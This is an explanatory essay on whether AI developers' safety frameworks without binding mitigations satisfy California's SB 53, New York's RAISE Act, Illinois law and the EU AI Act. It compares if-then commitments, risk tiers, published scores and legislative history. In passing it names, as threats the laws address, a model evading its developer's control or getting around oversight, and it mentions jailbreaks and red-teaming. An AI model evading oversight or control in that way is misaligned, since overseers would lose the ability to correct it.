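# Can safety frameworks without binding mitigations satisfy the law on frontier AI?

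## What safety frameworks are and which laws rely on them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it assesses and manages the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe. The developer typically names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes how it tests for them and what it will do if a model has them. Companies started publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California has required them since 1 January 2026, New York will require them from 1 January 2027, and Illinois from 1 January 2028. A developer can also adopt one to show that it meets its duties under the European Union's AI Act.

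Frameworks differ most in what happens after a worrying test result. Some developers have named specific safeguards in advance and promised to stop if they are not ready. Others sort models into levels of risk and leave the choice of safeguards for later. Now that frameworks have legal force, it matters whether a developer can satisfy the law with a framework that commits it to very little.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

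In ordinary use, a "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Lawmakers needed a measurable definition, so they used the amount of computation in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broad training data, general output, many possible uses) whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires a framework only from a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

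The computation threshold is crude. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above it at the time, though other major laboratories were expected to cross it soon. The Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*), but the legislature would have to adopt any change (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

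"Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 has two parts, and a danger must satisfy both. The harm has to be large: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. It also has to come about by one of these routes:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
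- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the size of the harm and the routes to it as alternatives, which makes the definition look much wider than it is. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the statute excludes some cases, such as information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

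The cyberattack route covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision. On a plain reading, an attack by a criminal gang that directed the model throughout would fall outside that route, however much damage it caused.

### Thresholds, evaluations and mitigations

A developer writing a framework usually starts from a threat model, a plausible account of how its AI could lead to a catastrophe. From this it derives a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer is supposed to respond. It then runs evaluations to test whether a model has reached the threshold or is close to it. If so, the developer turns to mitigations, the measures that lower the risk.

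METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives examples of each step for biological weapons. OpenAI set its "High" threshold at a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done using the tools of 2021. When Anthropic evaluated its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, it can appear to be below a threshold that it has crossed.

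There are two main kinds of mitigation. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get from a model, for instance by filtering its answers or restricting who has access. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Deployment mitigations depend on security, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

The threats that METR found most often in the frameworks were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. This list only partly overlaps with the one in SB 53. Companies generally count help to human hackers as a cyber risk, but SB 53's cyberattack route does not cover it. SB 53 also does not list automated AI research as a route to catastrophe, so it would matter under that law only if it led to a harm that is listed. A framework can therefore cover a wider range of dangers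 than the law and still be vague about what the developer will do.

### From company policy to statute

METR says it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies, and four more had joined by December 2025. By then twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

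California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, went well beyond this practice. It would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, put safety protocols in place before training began, and undergo annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the framework but dropped all of those requirements. In its findings, the legislature said the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", and justified the law by saying that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough.

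New York also began with a stricter bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December and, on 27 March 2026, signed the amendment that finalized it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the result as closer to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

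CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine such regimes and proposals, finds that the most burdensome proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That history affects how much to expect of the statutes, because lawmakers adopted a kind of document that companies had designed for themselves when nobody could sue them for breaking it.

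### What most frameworks contain

METR identified nine common elements and counted how many of the twelve published policies included each:

- capability thresholds (9 of 12);
- security for model weights (11);
- deployment mitigations (12);
- conditions for halting deployment (9);
- conditions for halting development (8);
- evaluations that aim to bring out a model's full capabilities (7);
- the timing and frequency of evaluations (9);
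- accountability, meaning internal or external oversight of whether the company follows its policy (12);
- a procedure for updating the policy (12).

Every company's framework addressed deployment mitigations, oversight and updates. Fewer set conditions under which the company would stop, and the fewest addressed how to get accurate test results.

These numbers record whether a policy covers a topic, not how strongly the company commits to acting on it. Amazon's policy counts as having capability thresholds, and it promises that the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" if a model crosses one. xAI's policy also counts, with thresholds that the company "may utilize". Meta, by contrast, wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The numbers date from December 2025, and Anthropic's entry is based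 on a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that the company rewrote two months later.

### The four legal regimes

The table covers the duty to have a framework or, in Europe, the duties that a framework helps to meet. Under the state laws, frontier model developers with revenues below $500 million have some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

| Regime | Start | Who is covered | Who enforces |
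|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenues over $500 million | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Act: 1 January 2027; framework duty and audits: 1 January 2028 | The same as California | Attorney General |
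| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Duties: 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that requires a framework does not apply until 1 January 2028. The Act's requirement for annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York has, begins the same day. The delay probably makes little practical difference to the framework, since a company large enough to fall under the Illinois law will already need one under California law.

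In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York also gives an office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules and the job of receiving incident reports. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

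The EU's counterpart to the frontier model is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a term that the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses alongside the American definitions. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can designate smaller models as well. The risks covered are also broader and, CSIS notes, include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Act imposes the duties, while the code of practice is voluntary. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter commits to writing a framework as a way of showing that it meets those duties.

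It is uncertain how long the state laws will last. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override state AI laws it considers cumbersome. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) mentions a bipartisan House draft that would add a federal definition of a frontier model.

### Three questions to keep apart

A safety framework can be legally binding without containing any binding mitigations. A framework is legally binding if a public authority can enforce it, as in California, where a large developer faces a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework. A binding mitigation is a safeguard that the developer has described concretely enough for an outsider to check and must have in place once a model reaches a threshold, with no discretion to go ahead without it. As Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, California's SB 53 does not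 prescribe the standards or methods that go into a framework, but it does require the company to follow the framework it has written. (Singer was a lead writer of the report that Newsom commissioned.)

Whether such a framework meets the letter of the law depends on what each statute or code requires it to contain. To enforce it, an Attorney General also needs a promise specific enough that a breach can be identified, and evidence that the company breached it. Compliance and enforceability don't determine whether the framework reduces risk. A company may have excellent safeguards despite a vague framework, or may keep every precise promise but have made the wrong ones.

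## If-then commitments and risk tiers without specified mitigations

A framework with binding mitigations usually takes the form of an if-then commitment. The company promises that if a model reaches a capability threshold, then certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will hold the model back until they are. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. (Karnofsky had worked on it with METR since 2023, and has since criticised triggers this rigid.)

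An if-then commitment takes the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be ...", along with a willingness to delay deployment or development if necessary. Such commitments appealed partly because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree to them. Those who expected dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, while those who thought such models were decades away would have to do little more than run tests. Karnofsky also hoped that companies would try the commitments voluntarily, so that regulators could later adopt the ones that worked.

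### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky's main example is about advice on making chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and even fewer want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would remove the expertise barrier. A complete if-then commitment needs seven parts, although Karnofsky does not number them. They are a trigger, a test, a required mitigation, a deadline, a fallback, a decision-maker and an exit clause.

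The trigger in the example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky's notes define most of these terms. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent. The notes don't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

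The ideal test would give people like this a model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that test, but researchers can approximate it with harmless organisms, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat service to learn where people get stuck. Most testing in 2024 consisted of biology and chemistry questions, which are easier than coaching someone through building a weapon. A model that does badly on these questions is probably below the threshold, but doing well doesn't show that a model is above it, so a commitment also has to cover the case where the testers can't tell.

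That case has since come up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped produce, reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Karnofsky's example requires two mitigations. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined attacker from getting the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Both requirements specify a result but not how to achieve it. To check the first, Karnofsky suggests a red team, a group that tries to get dangerous answers out of the model and certifies the safeguards only if those attempts fail. For the second, the research organisation RAND has published guidelines on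 the security needed against different kinds of attacker.

The deadline is the moment when the model acquires the ability. Nobody can observe that moment directly, so companies set a warning threshold that the model should reach earlier. Anthropic's first policy called for testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for more efficient methods). It aimed to set the threshold a factor of six below the level of concern, so that a model just under the threshold at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

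If the developer can't put the mitigations in place, the fallback is to avoid deploying or even storing such a model until it can. Karnofsky writes that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

The example leaves open who decides whether a model has reached the trigger and whether the safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky treats this as a separate enforcement question. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies at the time provided for board updates and some outside audits, but he expected commitments to eventually need the backing of regulation and a body of qualified auditors.

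Finally, a company may want an exception to its commitment if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Karnofsky cites wording suggested by METR under which the company could continue if it had strong reason to think that others were building comparably dangerous models and it had exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, so outsiders would at least learn that it had used the exception.

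### What remains when only the trigger is left

A framework that specifies no mitigation, deadline or fallback sorts models into risk tiers without committing the company to do anything about them. Few frameworks omit all three, but most omit at least one.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, defined dangerous capability levels and listed possible mitigations. As Karnofsky observed, it did not match the mitigations to the levels, so the company would decide case by case. Nor did it commit the company to pausing if mitigations were not ready, because the company could instead "implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests.

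OpenAI's framework of the time was nearly the reverse. It gave no detail on safeguards for deployment, but it set a firm rule that the company could deploy only models scored "medium" or below once mitigations were in place, although OpenAI did the scoring. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included both mitigations required for each level and a promise to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

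Risk tiers vary just as much. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has four, and Bengio and colleagues list safeguards for each, including real-time monitoring and prompt filtering at Level 2 and encryption at Level 3. NVIDIA has five, which mostly trigger paperwork and approval. A model at the fourth level needs a detailed risk assessment and the consent of a business unit leader, and one at the fifth needs the approval of an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. An auditor could check that the committee had met and approved the model, but that would not show whether the committee had required any particular safeguard.

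A risk tier without specified mitigations can still be useful. Staff who have to classify a model will probably test it, and a published classification warns customers and governments that the developer considers the model dangerous. But the developer fulfils its commitment by classifying the model, even if it then does nothing to reduce the risk.

### One threshold in four drafts

Suppose a company has four drafts of the biological weapons section of its framework. All four begin with the same words: "If our tests indicate that a model would give a college graduate with no specialist training a better than one-in-ten chance of making and releasing a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people, ..." The drafts are invented, but most resemble language in published frameworks.

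The strictest draft names the safeguards and provides for a halt:

> ... we will not release it until a filter screens every request and answer for biological weapons content, an outside team has tried for 200 hours to get past the filter and failed, and nobody can copy the model's weights without the approval of two people. If any of these is missing 30 days after the test, we will stop training more capable models until it is in place. Nobody may waive this rule.

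The company breaks this promise if it releases the model while any of the safeguards is missing, or if it continues training after the 30 days. The release is public, and the outside team knows whether it worked the required hours and what it found. Anyone with an account can get some idea of whether there is a filter by asking for things it should block. But only staff, auditors or an investigator with legal powers could find out who can copy the weights, whether training continued, and what the original test showed. Even with this draft, then, outsiders depend on the company for the test result that triggers the other requirements.

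Another draft requires a result and leaves the means to the company:

> ... we will not release it until our safeguards would reliably defeat a determined attacker without expert knowledge, and until a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights.

The breach here would be releasing the model with safeguards that were too weak. The best evidence would be a record of people getting past them, such as an internal red-team report or a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) found by an outside researcher. But the company could answer that the researcher was an expert, or that one success is compatible with "reliably", and someone would have to settle the argument.

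This draft is close to Karnofsky's own example. The original if-then commitment therefore does not yet contain a binding mitigation under a strict definition, which requires that an outsider be able to check the safeguard. It would if the company also said how it would measure "reliably". Karnofsky knew this, and wrote that the commitment would reduce risk only if someone implemented it well.

A looser draft leaves the choice of safeguards for later:

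> ... we will apply appropriate safeguards, which may include filters, restrictions on access and protection of the weights, and we may consider delaying its release.

A company that released the model without a filter would not have broken this promise, because the filter was only a possibility. It would break the promise only if it applied no safeguards, or ones so weak that nobody could reasonably call them appropriate. A user might notice that the model answers dangerous questions, but showing a breach would probably require internal records of what the company did and why it thought that was enough.

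The last draft is a bare tier:

> ... we will classify it as Tier 3.

A company that commits only to classifying its models by risk can break that commitment only by mislabeling a model or failing to label it. If it classifies a model correctly, it can release the model with no safeguards and still keep the commitment. To spot a breach, someone would need to see both the test results and the classification. Outsiders could run their own tests on a released model and dispute its label, but only if the company publishes the label.

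Small edits can greatly change how tightly a draft binds the company. If the company added "and we will publish the safeguards we have chosen before release" to the draft about appropriate safeguards, anyone could check whether it had published them and then hold it to the list. If it added "unless the chief executive judges that the benefits outweigh the risks" to the strictest draft, the named safeguards would become a default that the chief executive could set aside. And if it replaced the one-in-ten chance with "meaningful help", it would have wide discretion over when any of the drafts applied.

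The drafts also don't form a single scale from weak to strong, because the one that names safeguards is easier to check, while the one that requires a result is closer to what people want from safeguards. If attackers had learned to beat a named filter since the red team finished its 200 hours, a company could still satisfy the first draft by using that filter, but it could not honestly satisfy the second that way.

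A promise without a trigger can also be quite checkable. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, and the company said it would judge success by a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal had a test and a deadline, but no dangerous capability triggered it, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

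### How specific the published frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. The study, done at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks; analysing risks and setting thresholds; treating risks with mitigations and monitoring; and governance.

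For each criterion, a framework could score from 0% (no mention) through 50% (moderate detail with important gaps) to 100% (exemplary). Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups of criteria, another did it for governance, and two more reviewed everything.

| Company | Overall score | Score for risk treatment |
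|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% |
| Median | 18% | 21% |

The risk treatment column shows how well companies specify mitigations better than the overall score does, since risk treatment makes up only a quarter of that score. The results in this column are hardly better. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51% overall, so the low scores partly reflect companies' choices, as well as a young field's uncertainty about what to promise.

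The thresholds that trigger commitments are often vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and typically used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. OpenAI was a partial exception. One of its thresholds for self-improving AI was a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

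Stelling and colleagues also gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for evaluation frequency, because those companies had not committed to testing on a regular schedule.

No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere listed safeguards but did not specify which applied at each capability level. OpenAI described "potential safeguards", and Google DeepMind described measures that its response "may include". The draft that refers only to appropriate safeguards is therefore much closer to normal practice than the draft that names specific ones.

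Companies were generally more concrete about protecting model weights than about deployment safeguards. Amazon's description of its weight protections ran to nearly three pages, named particular encryption standards, and scored 74%, while the best score for deployment safeguards was 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies were more concrete here because security teams can borrow from established cybersecurity practice. xAI, however, wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero.

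Companies left themselves the most discretion over whether to halt. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. The highest score for a halting policy was 50%, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all received. Even among these four, xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model could fall outside its scope if an equally dangerous rival existed.

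Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's leadership had the final say on all decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remained after mitigation.

Companies also tended to promise that they would develop mitigations later. Google DeepMind wrote of "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations", and Anthropic had not yet defined the deployment standard for the level above its highest one at the time. The problem was worst for the risk of losing control of a model, where the median score for mitigations was 6% and companies mostly described lines of research. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be sensible when nobody knows what will work. But it means outsiders can't assess how well prepared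 a company is until the dangerous capability is close.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until its safeguards met a Critical standard. This fallback was firm, but Stelling and colleagues found that the document described security measures in detail only for the level below. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. An if-then commitment is supposed to settle which safeguards are required before a model approaches the threshold, but OpenAI was revising its framework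 when a model might be reaching it.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks in this state are better suited to helping companies learn to manage risk than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

### What the scores leave out

The study measured what companies had written down, so a company with good safeguards but a thin document would score badly, and one that ignored its own detailed document would score well. Companies do not always follow their frameworks. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a published report on a model's testing and limitations), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The scores also reflect whether a company described a process more than whether the process is any good, so a threshold set far too high would still earn credit.

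The scores also involved a fair amount of judgement. The study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which rates more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The criteria are deliberately ambitious. They come from an earlier proposal co-written by three of the same researchers and do not correspond to any statute, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company meets 18% of its legal duties.

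The scores are also getting old. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic now lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have also revised their frameworks in 2026. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments from one version of each framework to the next. Across those six companies' main 2026 revisions, Zhu's counts total 117 existing commitments weakened, removed or moved to another document, 45 strengthened, and 121 new ones.

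The direction of change varied a lot between companies. In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments and strengthened 4, but Google DeepMind and Meta each strengthened more than they weakened. These counts are a poor guide to the new ranking because they give a minor edit the same weight as the loss of a central promise. Zhu also relied on AI models for much of the classification, and no other person coded the changes independently.

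A more serious gap for the legal question is that Stelling and colleagues did not score the documents that the two top companies wrote with the law in mind. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's law, but they left it out because the Responsible Scaling Policy was more comprehensive. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 that explains how its practices fit the laws in California and the EU.

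More recent evidence suggests that the picture has not changed much. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular grading of AI companies, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it described the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

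### Whether frameworks reduce risk

None of this shows whether frameworks make anyone safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) judged their effectiveness "uncertain". It called them the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use, but found large differences in scope, thresholds and enforceability. It also found that frameworks usually lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that are normal in aviation and nuclear power. Malcolm Murray led one of the report's chapters and co-wrote the study of the twelve frameworks, so the two sources are not fully independent.

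The best evidence in favour is probably the set of releases in 2025 in which companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This is roughly what an if-then commitment requires, and the companies acted before anyone had proved that the danger was real. It is hard to tell how much the frameworks influenced these decisions, since a company worried about its reputation might have taken the same precautions without one.

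More generally, there is limited evidence on whether companies keep to their frameworks. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standardised outside audits. Bengio and colleagues cite one study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies, which found that the companies had fulfilled some commitments much better than others.

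## What California, New York and Illinois require a framework to say

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. Whether a framework with few commitments is lawful depends largely on how much a court would take "approaches" to require.

The ten matters, paraphrased from the enacted text in AGORA, are:

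- building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
- defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying mitigations, based on the results of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
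- using third parties to assess the risks and how well the mitigations work;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone;
- internal governance to make sure that the company carries out these processes;
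- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The list contains no numbers, required tests or named safeguards. The developer picks its own thresholds and mitigations. The item on standards comes closest to an outside benchmark, but the statute does not name any standards, and the developer only has to describe its approach to using them.

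### Testing a framework made only of tiers

Suppose a company's framework sorts models into three tiers by how much they would help someone make a biological weapon. It describes the tests for each tier and names the committee that assigns models to tiers, but doesn't commit the company to safeguards at any tier.

This framework covers thresholds, since SB 53 expressly allows "multiple-tiered thresholds". Several other required items, such as updates, incidents and governance, have little to do with tiers, and the company could cover each by adding a page.

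The company could write only that it doesn't apply any mitigations under "applying mitigations". It can review its test results before deployment, but not the adequacy of its mitigations, because it has none. Outside experts could check what the model is able to do, but they would have no safeguards to assess. Classifying a model also doesn't protect its weights, and it assesses the risk from internal use without managing it.

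Now suppose the company adds this paragraph:

> After each classification, our safety committee will decide which safeguards are appropriate. These may include filters, limits on access, protection of the weights and restrictions on internal use. Before we release the model, the committee will review whether they are adequate, with outside advice where useful.

The company has now addressed every item it had missed, at least briefly. It describes a way of applying mitigations, ties them to test results and reviews them before deployment. But it hasn't committed to any safeguard, and the committee could decide that none is appropriate.

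The two legal questions are therefore whether a framework must provide for mitigation at all and whether it must be specific about that mitigation.

### Whether a framework must provide for mitigation

The argument that a framework must include mitigations begins with SB 53's definition of a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document that only sorts models into tiers has a protocol for assessing risk but none for mitigating it. On this reading, a company that publishes only such a document has not published a framework. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty for failure to publish a "compliant document" without proving that the company broke a promise.

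Other parts of the statute support the same reading. A review of the "adequacy of mitigations" makes sense only if there are mitigations to review. When a large developer releases a model, it must also summarise the steps it took to fulfil the "requirements" of its framework, which would be an odd duty if a framework didn't need any requirements. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave parts of a statute without effect, and SB 53 requires them to construe it liberally in line with its purposes.

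Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes further, describing the law's catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate, but such a duty is hard to find in the text. The legislature mentions "due care" only in its findings, where it observes that collective safety depends partly on developers taking it. The violations that carry a penalty concern documents, false statements, incident reports and failure to follow the framework. A developer that took too little care but committed none of these violations would not owe a penalty under SB 53.

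On the opposite reading, the law requires only disclosure. A company must describe its approach to mitigation, but that approach could be to decide later, or perhaps to do nothing. The best-known support for this reading is *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the 11 September analysis of the nearly final bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Presumably, a company required to explain whether it mitigates a risk may answer that it does not.

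This reading also fits the Act's emphasis on transparency. If a company publicly admitted that it had no safeguards, customers and legislators would learn something important, and the legislature could respond by passing a stricter law.

But the word "whether" comes from the committee's analysis and isn't in the statute's list of ten matters. California courts generally turn to committee analyses only when the statute's text is ambiguous. The other half of the committee's sentence fits both readings, because a law can require a company to have some protocol for mitigation without setting a standard for it.

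### What the legislature took out

The committee had also used the phrase "whether and how" two months earlier, about a stricter version of the bill. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025) covered a version that required a "safety and security protocol" describing "in specific detail" the mitigations a developer takes and how it assesses whether they work. The protocol also had to cover how far outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments. Since the committee described both versions in the same words, "whether and how" was probably a loose summary and not a careful interpretation of either.

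In July the committee proposed strengthening the bill further. Its amendments would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and to document any mitigations they adopted in response. They would also have required annual audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. By September the legislature had narrowed the bill considerably, which the committee attributed to "opposition concerns". The table shows the main changes. Its middle column combines the July version with amendments made over the summer, so no single draft necessarily contained everything listed there.

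| Subject | Earlier in 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the document | Mitigations and testing procedures "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" ten matters |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changing the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
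| Cyberattacks covered | Those that a model carries out or assists | Those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | Developer publishes its reasoning | No such duty |

The deletion of "in specific detail" is better evidence for the disclosure-only reading than anything the committee wrote about the final bill. Legislators replaced a text that required a framework to state the mitigations themselves with one that requires it to state an approach, so a court that read specified mitigations into SB 53 would be restoring a requirement the legislature had removed. Legislators had also seen Governor Newsom veto SB 1047, which, according to the committee's July analysis, would have required reasonable safeguards and prohibited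 the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Other changes strengthened the bill. The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. In the committee's July summary, a developer had to write, implement and publish its protocol, but by September it also had to "comply with" the protocol. Legislators asked for less detail but made it clearer that a developer had to follow whatever it wrote.

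The July version would also have required a developer to describe how, "if at all", it excluded some models from its protocol, and "the extent to which, and how" it would use third parties. The drafters evidently knew how to write a requirement that a company could meet by saying it did nothing. The enacted list contains no such wording, for mitigations or anything else, which slightly favours the stricter reading.

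The text and its history fit a reading between the two. A framework probably needs some protocol for mitigation, so a bare set of tiers probably does not comply. But SB 53 does not require the protocol to name safeguards or to rule out going ahead without them. Having a committee choose "appropriate" safeguards after each test is an organizational protocol for mitigating risk, even if a weak one. The law therefore does not require binding mitigations, and the company with bare tiers could probably make its framework lawful by adding the paragraph above.

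### Changing a framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

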